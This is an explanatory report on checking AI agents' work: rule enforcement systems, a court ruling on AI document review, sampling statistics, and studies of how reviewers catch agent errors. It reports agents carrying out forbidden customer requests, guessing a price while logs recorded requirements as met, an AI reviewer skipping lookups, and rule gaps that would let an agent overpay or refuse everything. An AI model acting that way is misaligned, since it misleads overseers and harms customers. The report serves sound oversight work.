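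Plans helped the agents finish tasks. In 23 retail tasks without Soteria, Opus collected all the information for the request and then handed the customer to a person. A plan specified which change to make and when. But Opus's performance without Soteria was unusually low. In tests by Kamath and colleagues, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, also without enforcement, completed 76.5% of similar retail tasks with no violations, compared with 46.5% for Opus here. The two studies used different versions of the tasks and different rules, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but Soteria might add less to an agent with a better basic setup.

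On Toolathlon, the two Claude models completed fewer tasks when the rules were enforced. Opus finished 13 of the 43 tasks without Soteria and 8 with it. Only 5 of the 13 were free of violations, so whether the drop is a loss depends on how much the company cares about the rules.

Most of these figures come from a single run per task. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing only three retries per plan to save money. Soteria completed 50.8% of the tasks on average, with a 95% interval from 46.3% to 55.3%. AgentSpec, an existing rule checker that makes no plans, completed 48.0% without a violation, so Soteria's lead could be due to chance. However, AgentSpec let through about four violations per run.

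Agent-C's results show how much the benefit depends on the model. The figures are the shares of tasks completed without breaking a rule:

| Model | Retail, no enforcement | Retail, Agent-C | Airline, no enforcement | Airline, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 42.1% | 12.0% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.5% | 52.8% | 14.7% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5% | 53.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 73.6% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
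| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.5% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

Agent-C allowed no violations either. The small Qwen models gained much more than the stronger models, which gained 1.5 to 4.8 points. The main benefit for a strong model may be protection against dishonest customers. In 17 retail scenarios where the customer wanted something forbidden, Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of them without enforcement and in none with Agent-C.

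### Added time and the side effects of blocking

Soteria writes a new plan each time the customer replies. Planning typically added 0.4–2.7 seconds per reply, depending on the model, and up to 8 seconds in the slowest 1% of cases. The cost of an airline task rose from 2–32 cents to 13–80 cents. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, tasks cost less to run with Soteria for all four models because the models wasted fewer steps. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C raised the average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds, a 44% increase.

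Blocking can also make an agent's work worse. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses one rule language to score finished runs, block calls and train models. It tested seven models on artificial procedures with simple arithmetic tools and scored each run from 0 to 1 according to the rules it obeyed. When the software blocked a call with a warning but allowed it if the agent insisted, five models improved. Gemma-4-31B, for example, rose from 0.79 to 0.96. The two models that started with the best scores got slightly worse. Stopping the run after repeated violations was the worst of the three settings for four models, because they could no longer recover.

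Training a small Qwen model on the same score had a larger effect. Its share of correct answers on the full benchmark rose from 13% to 57%, and its tool calls per task fell from 51 to 9.

Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping an agent halfway through a transaction can do harm. If a refund agent marks the kettle order as refunded and a rule then blocks the payment, the records will show that the customer has been paid when she hasn't. A company should therefore decide in advance which steps to undo after a block and when to call in an employee.

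### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the written rules express the whole policy. He and colleagues checked each policy clause by clause to make sure each enforceable requirement for changing data had at least one rule. This doesn't guarantee that the rules are right. The airline pays compensation of $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The rule printed in the paper accepts either amount, and a separate rule accepts either kind of disruption. An agent could therefore pay three delayed passengers $300 instead of $150 without breaking a rule.

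Agent-C's refund rule has a similar gap. The policy requires an existing gift card, but the printed rule checks only that the name of the payment method contains "gift_card". Unless the refund tool checks further, a refund to somebody else's gift card would go through.

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of such translations because it compares its system's verdicts with human labels. The system takes its rules from the documentation of "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that agents use, and checks the whole record of a run against them. It caught 69 of 72 runs that broke a rule, while AgentSpec caught 34, and it raised 8 false alarms on 80 harmless runs. One false alarm came from a rule about changing calendar entries in bulk. The translation left out "in bulk", so the system flagged a single rescheduled appointment. The check took 0.27 seconds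 on average, and the translation took about four seconds.

The second assumption is that tools behave as their contracts say. Soteria checks each result against the postcondition and stops the run if they don't match, but by then the tool has already acted. The monitor may also miss some of a tool's actions. VIGIL missed a violation because the log recorded only that the agent had run a script. That script had created an archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between. Kamath and colleagues also assume that nobody else changes the data in the meantime. In a busy refund department, someone else could pay the same claim between the agent's lookup and its payment.

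Finally, the proof assumes that facts from the conversation are true. In a longer version of the cancellation plan, an insured customer may cancel for health reasons or bad weather, and the plan takes the reason as an input. Dafny can prove that the plan handles the word "health" correctly, but not that the customer is ill. Agent-C's tests have the same weakness where a rule requires the customer's consent, because the agent calls the tool that records the consent. Soteria can attach conditions to a model's interpretation of a text, for example that the flights the model selects have enough seats, and it checks those conditions during the run. If the company has a record of a fact, such as the original payment method, a rule can use that record instead of the customer's statement.

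Even with perfect rules and honest customers, the proof doesn't rule out a wrongful refusal. All 24 airline rules restrict what the agent may do, so a plan to refuse every request without calling a tool would satisfy them all.

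## Sampling the work of an AI document reviewer: Schulte v. LinkedIn

Rules about an agent's actions can't settle whether a refusal was justified or whether an email is relevant to a lawsuit. Somebody has to read the file, and when there are hundreds of thousands of files, people can read only a sample. American courts have dealt with this problem for years because of discovery, the process in which each side in a civil lawsuit has to search its own records and hand over the relevant ones.

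On June 30, 2026, Laurel Beeler, a federal magistrate judge in California, ruled in Schulte v. LinkedIn, a case in which an AI model decided which documents were relevant. Subscribers to LinkedIn's paid version accuse the company of monopolising professional networking and overcharging them. In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026) describes the ruling as the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on relevance. In 2012 Peck, now a retired magistrate judge, wrote the first ruling to approve an earlier generation of review software.

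### What LinkedIn did

ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* sets out the process:

1. LinkedIn designated 19 employees whose files it would search.
2. It applied 25 search strings to those files, which left 204,444 documents.
3. Relativity aiR, a product based on a large language model, compared the text of each document with written criteria and made the final decision on its relevance.
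4. People checked samples of documents from each relevance category.

The earlier software learned from examples that lawyers had labelled, but aiR used none. aiR's task is simpler than a refund agent's, because it sorts documents and doesn't act on them. But a company checking a month of refund decisions also has to work out how much it can learn from a sample.

LinkedIn disclosed the search strings and its use of aiR on May 15. It gave the other details after the plaintiffs asked for more information on May 23.

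### Why the court refused the validation figures

The plaintiffs wanted LinkedIn to drop the search strings and run aiR on all of the 19 employees' files. They also asked for its validation figures: the estimated share of discarded documents that were relevant, the document error rate, and the number of people checking the AI's decisions. They did not object to an AI model making those decisions.

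Beeler denied every request. The files of just two employees came to about 800 gigabytes, and the plaintiffs hadn't shown that any of the search strings was deficient. She did order the two sides to discuss the strings.

eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her two reasons for refusing the validation figures. First, an earlier order in the case required a party only to disclose that it would use "Technology Assisted Review" to filter out documents. Beeler treated aiR as a form of such review, so LinkedIn had done what the order required. Second, courts are reluctant to let one side investigate how the other conducted its search, and they require evidence of a specific deficiency. The plaintiffs had pointed only to the 204,444 documents, and she held that this number alone was not enough.

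So the court did not find that aiR's decisions were accurate, and nobody had asked it to. The ruling also binds no other court.

The argument for refusing is that a company usually knows best how to search its own data. New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) identifies this principle behind the decision. If every opponent could audit every search, lawsuits would become even slower and more expensive. But ComplexDiscovery points out that only the party holding the discarded documents can measure how many of them are relevant. The plaintiffs therefore need evidence of a gap before they can see the figures that would best reveal one. They can still look for missing email threads, or for documents that other companies have handed over and LinkedIn hasn't.

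Parties can avoid this dispute by agreeing on the figures in advance. Another magistrate judge in the same district approved such an agreement in James v. Cerebras a week after Beeler's ruling, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). The agreement requires the parties to disclose their prompts and to check a random sample of the documents the AI excludes, with a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. They expect no more than 3% of the excluded documents to be relevant. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026), a commentary from an association of e-discovery specialists, advises lawyers to negotiate such terms at the start of a case. The same advice suits a company buying an AI service, since the supplier may otherwise have no duty to disclose the results of its checks.

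### Accepting a batch on the evidence of a sample

Manufacturers faced this problem long before courts did. In the 1920s, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories worked out how to judge a delivery of telephone parts without testing every part. In their method, called acceptance sampling, an inspector checks a random sample from a batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the number of errors found. A plan for one batch sets the sample size and the acceptance number, which is the most errors the sample can contain for the batch to pass.

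Suppose the made-up refund department checks 300 of its 10,000 monthly decisions and accepts the month only if all 300 are right. If a share *p* of the decisions is wrong, the chance of acceptance is approximately

$$(1-p)^{300}.$$

The international standard for acceptance sampling is ISO 2859-1, whose current edition dates from 2026. It builds on tables that the American military used during and after the Second World War. The user chooses an acceptance quality limit, the worst average error rate that is still tolerable over a long series of batches. For a batch of 10,000 and a limit of 1%, the standard plan in the 1999 edition is to check 200 items and accept up to five errors. The two plans behave very differently:

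| Errors in the batch | Accepted: 300 checked, no errors allowed | Accepted: 200 checked, up to 5 errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 5% | 98% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 79% |
| 3% | 0.01% | 44% |
| 5% | Practically 0 | 6% |

Every plan has two risks. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a good batch. Under the strict plan, a month with only ten wrong decisions fails 26% of the time. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a bad batch. Under the more lenient plan, a month with 300 wrong decisions passes 44% of the time. A larger sample can reduce both risks, but changing only the acceptance number reduces one and increases the other.

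The ISO plan is lenient because the standard is meant for a long series of batches from the same supplier. If two out of five successive batches fail, the inspector switches to a tighter plan, which in this case allows only three errors. A batch with 2% errors then passes 43% of the time instead of 79%. A company that copies the sample size from the standard but leaves out the switching rule loses much of the protection.

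Dodge and Romig had inspectors check every item in a rejected batch and replace the bad ones. If the refund department did the same under the strict plan, and its reviewers caught every error, at most about 12 wrong decisions a month would remain on average, however bad the agent was. This is because people would correct the many rejected months of a bad agent, while a good agent would make few errors. The worst case is an agent that errs about 0.33% of the time, because 37% of its months would still pass without a full check.

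How much the department has to review depends on how many errors the agent makes. With 199 expected errors, the department would reject the agent's work almost every month and end up reviewing nearly all 10,000 decisions.

### What a clean sample proves

A sample without errors doesn't prove that the batch has none. To find the highest error rate compatible with the result, one looks for the *p* at which a clean sample of *n* items would have only a 5% chance:

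$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the department finds no errors in a sample of 300 items, the bound is 0.99%, so it can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is no more than about 1%, or 100 wrong decisions in 10,000. One error in the sample would raise the bound to 1.6%, and six would raise it to almost 4%.

The size of the batch hardly affects these figures unless the sample is a large part of the batch. A clean sample of 300 supports nearly the same bound for 10,000 decisions as for a million.

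Demonstrating a very low error rate takes a large sample. A bound of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 clean items, which is three months of the department's work. To show at 95% confidence that no more than one of a single month's 10,000 decisions was wrong, the department would need a clean sample of 7,764, so it might as well check them all.

### Recall and elusion

For LinkedIn's opponents, the overall error rate is not the most useful figure, because most of the documents in a lawsuit are irrelevant and easy to discard. They want to know how many of the relevant ones they will receive. That share is the recall. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are actually relevant:

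$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant documents found}}{\text{all relevant documents}}, \qquad \text{elusion} = \frac{\text{relevant documents discarded}}{\text{all documents discarded}}.$$

Suppose an AI reviewer correctly identifies 1,000 relevant documents and discards 90,000 others, with an elusion of 1%. It has then thrown out 900 relevant documents, and its recall is

$$\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000 + 900} = 53\%.$$

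The reviewer made the right decision on 99% of the documents but missed nearly half of the relevant ones. At an elusion of 3%, the ceiling in the Cerebras agreement, it would have missed 2,700 relevant documents, and its recall would have been only 27%. A limit on elusion therefore means little unless one also knows how many relevant documents the reviewer found.

The strict plan from the factory example gives weak protection here. If people check 300 of the 90,000 discarded documents and find nothing relevant, elusion could still be about 1%, so recall could be as low as 53%. Higher targets need much larger samples, again without a single relevant document in them:

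| Recall to be shown | Most relevant documents it may have missed | Clean sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 900 | About 300 |
| 80% | 250 | About 1,070 |
| 90% | 111 | About 2,400 |

Traylor's *How to Scale Defensible Generative AI Results for Document Review* presents recall and elusion from the perspective of Relativity, the company that makes aiR. She credits such figures with much of the earlier software's legal acceptance, yet the plaintiffs in Schulte couldn't obtain them for aiR, its successor.

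### Two ways to estimate recall

The way to estimate recall that takes less work is to sample only the discarded documents. The number of relevant documents found comes from the reviewer's own count, and the number missed is estimated from the sample. The more thorough way is to sample every category, including the documents marked relevant.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* shows how far apart the results can be. The example is a review with the earlier software, which predicts which documents are relevant and passes the most promising ones to people, who make the decisions. Of five million documents, people marked 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and nobody read the other four million. A second check of a sample from each group gives these estimates:

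| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

Recall is 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%, when calculated from only the sample of unread documents. It is 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%, when calculated from all three samples. The first calculation treats every decision by the human reviewers as correct, so it leaves out the 300,000 relevant documents they read and rejected.

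The numbers in that example are invented, but the gap is real. O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, compared the two methods during a lawsuit in Ireland. Two of the paper's authors, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, are well-known researchers in this field. According to ACEDS, the test used 169,000 documents from a collection of more than 300 million, and the results included these five pairs:

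| Recall estimated from discarded documents only | Recall estimated from all categories |
|---|---|
| 94% | 65% |
| 91% | 55% |
| 89% | 69% |
| 67% | 42% |
| 40% | 24% |

The cheaper method overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points. These cases were selected, so the typical gap may be smaller. The people involved also have a stake in this. Grossman wrote the court order that made the three-sample test well known, and Douglas Forrest, who wrote the ACEDS article, has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in several large cases. The paper doesn't name the software that used the cheaper method, but Forrest identifies it as Relativity's.

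A June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave found a similar gap, though its conclusion favours Relativity's newer product. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that Robert Keeling and colleagues had two systems review 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. Relativity aiR found 88% of the relevant documents, while a team of 24 people working with Relativity's older software found 64%. Yet the team's estimated recall was 100%, because a sample of the documents that the older software had set aside contained nothing relevant. The missing documents were among those that people had read and wrongly rejected, which the sample didn't cover.

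Sampling all categories requires people to read more documents, but sampling only the discarded documents saves reading only if they accept a less certain estimate of recall. Bill Dimm shows that an estimate made from the discarded documents depends on two uncertain quantities, the number of relevant documents missed and the total number of relevant documents. Reaching the same certainty therefore takes just as much reading with either method. Courts have begun to insist on sampling all categories. According to ACEDS, judges in lawsuits over Uber and over insulin prices rejected proposals to sample only the discarded documents.

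### What LinkedIn's samples could show

LinkedIn's reviewers sampled every relevance category, so they avoided the main weakness of the cheaper method. Suppose aiR marked 20,000 of the 204,444 documents as relevant and discarded the other 184,444 (LinkedIn's real figures are not public). Reviewers check 500 documents from each group, confirm 450 of those marked relevant, and find 10 relevant ones among the discarded. The estimates are then 18,000 relevant documents found and 3,689 missed, which gives a recall of 83%.

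That figure is imprecise, because finding 10 relevant documents in a sample of 500 is compatible with an elusion rate from 1.1% to 3.6%. That range alone puts recall between 73% and 90%.

The estimate also depends on the people who check the samples, who make mistakes too. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues argue in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) that a recall estimate is valid only if the checkers judge the documents independently. They recommend mixing the samples into the ordinary review so that the checkers don't know what the system decided. A checker who knows that the system rejected every document in a pile may expect to find nothing relevant.

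A sample of aiR's decisions can't show what the 25 search strings removed beforehand. If the strings kept only 80% of the relevant documents and aiR found 83% of those, the plaintiffs would receive 66% of all the relevant documents, a share called end-to-end recall. According to the law firm Sidley, the judge in Tremblay v. OpenAI, a 2024 copyright case, required the parties to disclose end-to-end recall. A refund department has the same problem if a web form turns some customers away before the agent sees their claims.

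### Batches of an agent's decisions

Dodge could assume that the parts in one delivery were much alike, because the same machines had made them. A month of refund decisions is far more mixed. A random sample of 300 contains only about three of the department's 100 two-parcel orders. The agent gets every two-parcel order wrong, but a reviewer who finds six errors, three of them on these orders, could easily mistake the pattern for bad luck.

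The department can instead divide the claims into groups and sample each one separately. Suppose it checks 30 two-parcel orders and finds all 30 wrong, then checks 270 other claims and finds three wrong. Simply adding these up would give an error rate of 33 in 300, or 11%. The correct estimate weights each group by its share of all claims:

$$0.01 \times \frac{30}{30} + 0.99 \times \frac{3}{270} = 2.1\%.$$

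The sample is no larger than before, and it leaves no doubt about the two-parcel orders. But someone first has to suspect that those orders are worth separating from the rest. Useful groups to start with are refusals, unusual products, claims near a deadline and claims on which repeated runs disagree.

A model update can turn one batch into two. Imagine that a new version arrives late in the month and raises the error rate from 2% to 6% on the last 2,000 claims. A sample of 300 from the whole month would contain eight or nine errors on average instead of six, and chance alone produces eight or more in about a quarter of ordinary months. A sample of 300 from the last 2,000 claims would contain about 18. The department should therefore start a new batch whenever the model, the instructions or the refund policy changes. It should also discard its record of accepted months, which describes the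 old version. (Tests before the update can catch some of these problems, but only on the claims that the testers thought of.)

Errors can also come in clusters, for example when the delivery database is out of date for a day. This doesn't bias a sample of claims drawn at random from the whole month. It matters when a manager saves time by checking 30 claims from each of ten days. If errors on the same day have a correlation of 0.1, the formula used earlier for panels of AI judges applies:

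$$\frac{300}{1 + 29 \times 0.1} = 77.$$

The 300 claims then provide about as much information as 77 drawn at random.

Finally, an ordinary plan counts a mistake of 5 euros and one of 5,000 euros equally. Auditors often deal with this by sampling euros instead of claims. If the month's claims add up to 800,000 euros, they list the claims in sequence, pick a random starting point and select the claim containing every 2,667th euro, which gives about 300 selections. A claim for 800 euros is ten times as likely to be selected as one for 80, and any claim above 2,667 euros is certain to be selected. The auditor should use the amount claimed, not the amount paid, because nothing was paid on a wrongly refused claim, so it would never be selected.

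Some errors can be severe even when the claim is small, such as disclosing one customer's data to another. If this happens once in 10,000 claims, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. A company that can't tolerate even one such error has to block it in advance or check every case instead of relying on a sample.

### Letting an AI model rate every item first

People can often get the same precision from fewer checks if an AI model first sorts all the decisions into those that look wrong and those that look right. People then check a random sample from each group. The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out the theory of this two-stage sampling in the 1930s for surveys in which one question was cheap to ask and another was expensive.

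Suppose 200 of the department's 10,000 decisions are wrong. An AI rater flags 240 decisions, of which 140 really are wrong, and overlooks the other 60 errors. The uncertainty of an estimate from *n* checks is its standard error. For a simple random sample, it is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98}}{\sqrt n} = \frac{0.140}{\sqrt n}.$$

With two groups that make up shares $W_1$ and $W_2$ of the batch and have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the best division of the checks gives

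$$\frac{W_1\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)} + W_2\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}{\sqrt n} = \frac{0.088}{\sqrt n}.$$

The required number of checks falls to (0.088/0.140)², or about 0.4, of the original number. The department could check 119 decisions instead of 300, with 16 from the flagged group and 103 from the rest. It would need rough estimates of the two error rates beforehand, perhaps from the previous month.

The number of checks saved depends on whether the rater makes the same mistakes as the agent. A rater that also misreads the two-parcel rule misses all 100 of those errors. If it catches as many of the other errors as the first rater and raises as many false alarms, it flags 170 decisions, of which 70 are wrong. The department then needs about 223 checks, nearly twice as many as with the first rater.

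Even a useless rater doesn't bias the estimate, provided people check random samples of both flagged and unflagged decisions and the department weights the results correctly. But a busy department may check only the flagged decisions. It would then have no evidence about errors the rater missed, and its reported error rate would depend on the rater's judgment.

The smaller sample also gives a weak guarantee about the decisions that the rater considered right. If people check 103 of these and find no errors, up to 2.9% of them, or about 280 decisions, could still be wrong. Lowering this bound to 1% takes about 300 checks in that group. But the ratings also help the department find individual errors. By reviewing all 240 flagged decisions, it could correct up to 140 of the 200 errors, whereas a random sample of 240 would contain about five.

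## How often reviewers catch an agent's errors

Reviewers often miss errors in the decisions they read, but the sampling calculations in the previous section assume that they notice every one. The catch rate is the share of errors in the reviewed decisions that a reviewer finds. Until the department knows this rate, a sample with no reported errors is little evidence that the agent's decisions were correct.

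*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that having a reviewer does not ensure reliable review. An agent that keeps asking for permission leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. People also tend to accept a system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. Several recent experiments suggest how many errors reviewers miss as a result.

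### An agent that guessed a ticket price

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three Microsoft Research studies with 12 participants each. The participants all worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents. They checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and keeps a log of its plan, actions and screenshots of the pages it visits.

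In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at the same time and could correct the agent as it worked:

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the cart | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website | 10 | 5 |
| Calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

The family in the aquarium task had two adults and two children, aged five and two, and planned four visits. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer. The agent also assumed the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents can get different prices, and only two participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website,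 but said "I'm just gonna trust it".

The ten wrong results out of twelve measure how well the person and the agent did together, not how often people caught errors. Some people found an error and still ended up with a wrong answer. Similarly, a reviewer in a refund department who spots a wrong amount still has to find the right one.

### Why a reasonable process misled people

In the second study, 12 people, eight of them from the first, looked at finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They could always open the full log, but also received one of three summaries. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

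| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 |
| Short text with links to screenshots | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 |

Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference between the summaries. On some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgment.

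People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But an agent can have a sensible plan and still carry out a step badly. For example, the obvious way to compare annual passes with daily tickets is to look up the prices, multiply the daily price by the number of visits and subtract. A flowchart can show these same steps whether the agent found the youth price or guessed it.

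The summaries also relied on the agent's own account, so if the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the researchers marked it as met too. A participant who read only the summary was comparing the agent's answer with the agent's description of its work, and either could be wrong about the website. A list of actions also leaves out what the agent failed to do, such as scrolling down to a section of recipes.

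A refund reviewer can miss an agent's mistake when every step looks reasonable. For an order sent in two parcels, the screen might show that the agent found the order, checked the delivery date, saw that the return period had expired and refused the refund. The reviewer can find the mistake only by looking at the second parcel's delivery date, which the agent never used. A review screen should therefore show all the delivery records directly from the database, not just the ones the agent mentions.

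Hiding the process altogether isn't a good solution. The checklist was the least process-oriented summary, and some participants found it confusing. Participants using it went back to the full log more often and spent an average of 542 seconds on each wrong answer, compared with 427 seconds for the flowchart.

### A faster display and more confident mistakes

For the third study, the researchers built a new display that linked the checklist to the relevant parts of the log and highlighted the evidence in the screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the original log for four answers and the new display for the other four. They had about five minutes for each answer and could use the web freely.

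| | Original log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

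The paper reports accuracy as percentages, but these are the only counts that fit its averages. People caught the same number of errors with the new display as with the old one. Their accuracy rose slightly only because they accepted two right answers that they would otherwise have rejected.

The change in confidence could be a bigger problem. With the original log, people were less confident when they missed an error than when they accepted a correct answer, so a supervisor could have looked for missed errors by rereading the cases that reviewers accepted with some doubt. That difference disappeared with the new display. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks may have contributed, since they also appeared next to requirements that the agent had wrongly reported as met.

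Twelve people are too few for precise conclusions. Across both displays, participants caught 26 of 48 errors, or 54%, with a 95% interval from about 40% to 67%. Even that interval is too narrow, because it is calculated as if the judgments were independent, when the same 12 people judged the same four wrong answers. The display's effect on overall accuracy was 0.18 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so it could have made people noticeably worse or much better. The interval for the increase in confidence after a missed error barely excludes zero, at 0.01 to 1.88. The time saved could be due to chance.

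The study shows that people can miss many errors even when they are looking for them and have several minutes for each case. Many participants redid the task themselves, and several said they would not make that effort in everyday life. Catch rates at work could therefore be lower.

The two wrongly rejected answers also matter, because most of an agent's decisions are right. If reviewers in the made-up refund department did as well as people with the original log, they would catch about 108 of the 199 wrong decisions but also object to about 800 of the 9,801 right ones. The estimate of 800 is based on only two cases, which is far too few to rely on. A department that measures how many errors its reviewers catch should also count how many right decisions they reject.

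### Programmers who tested the wrong thing

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people check an agent's work. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python had a coding agent write six short functions. Two were correct, two visibly failed an automatic check, and two passed it despite a hidden defect. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functionality.

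Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which there was a usable result, or 39%. The rate varied enormously by task:

| Task | What would expose the defect | Fixed | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Two classes, one starting exactly when the other ends | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | One person who attended two classes | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
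| Find each machine's current status | Two readings that arrive in the wrong order | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Build a waiting list | An earlier request that appears later in the data | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate labels | The same label in upper and lower case | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Add up members' charges | A charge and a refund of the same amount | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

Confidence hardly changed from task to task, while the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75%. Of the 43 solutions that still contained the hidden defect, 34 came with a confidence rating of 4 or 5.

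The participants had not simply been lazy. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one check beyond the required one. But in 23 cases they did only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to look over its code. In 40 cases, they tested a risk related to the particular task, and 35 of these tests produced evidence that could reveal the defect. Five times, the participant had this evidence on the screen and didn't recognise it. They recognised the defect in the other 30 cases and fixed it in 26. (Two more people fixed a defect in other ways.)

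The task with the charges shows how specific a useful test has to be. The faulty program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so if a member pays 80 euros and gets 80 euros back, it gives a total of 80 instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this error, and neither would testing a cancelled charge, even though the task also covers cancellations.

The class schedule had the lowest rate, and its defect appears only at an exact boundary. The last day of a return period is the same kind of boundary. A reviewer is more likely to find an error there if asked on the form "When did the last parcel arrive, and when did the customer claim?" than if asked whether the decision looks right.

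Beginning programmers fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate ones 39% and advanced ones 57%. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't, although part of that difference may be the time it took to make the repair.

Reviewers' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful than their confidence, but only for comparing cases checked by the same person. The sixteen people who fixed one hidden defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher on the case they fixed. A manager could ask reviewers which cases they checked less carefully than usual.

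After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. The share of defects fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but more of the checks were relevant and they interpreted the results better. Practice may explain some of this improvement.

A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The evidence is weak because the second group had only six people.

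Experienced developers take similar shortcuts at work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use agents and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, which makes sense if errors do little harm. But a passing test is weak evidence if nobody knows which errors it can detect.

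### An AI reviewer with a limited number of lookups

Companies may hope that an AI reviewer will check more patiently than a person. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested this on short financial briefs. Each brief gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies from their quarterly reports. In some briefs, Lijo replaced one of the nine figures with a wrong one, for instance by swapping digits or using a figure from an older period. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could check a brief only by looking up lines in the companies' statements, one at a time.

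| Lookups allowed | Wrong figures caught, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (0%) |
| 1 | 8 (32%) |
| 3 | 12 (48%) |
| 9 | 25 (100%) |

The AI reviewer caught no errors when it read a brief without consulting the records. Its first lookup caught the error more often than checking a figure at random would have, which is about 15% of the time. With nine lookups, it checked every figure and caught every error, although a perfect score on 25 briefs is still compatible with a catch rate of about 87%. By this measure, the best way to improve an AI reviewer is to make sure it looks up every figure.

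When the reviewer could choose what to check, it did not always check every figure. It was told to count a lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of the briefs were wrong. In one experiment, 12 of 40 briefs (30%) contained an error. The reviewer caught all 12 when told the true rate, but when told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 briefs and missed nine of the errors.

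Warning the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped, and it still missed seven errors. In 26 of the 40 briefs, the reviewer described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing. A company should therefore specify which records an AI reviewer has to check and use the log to confirm that it checked them. The company also shouldn't tell the reviewer how reliable the agent is.

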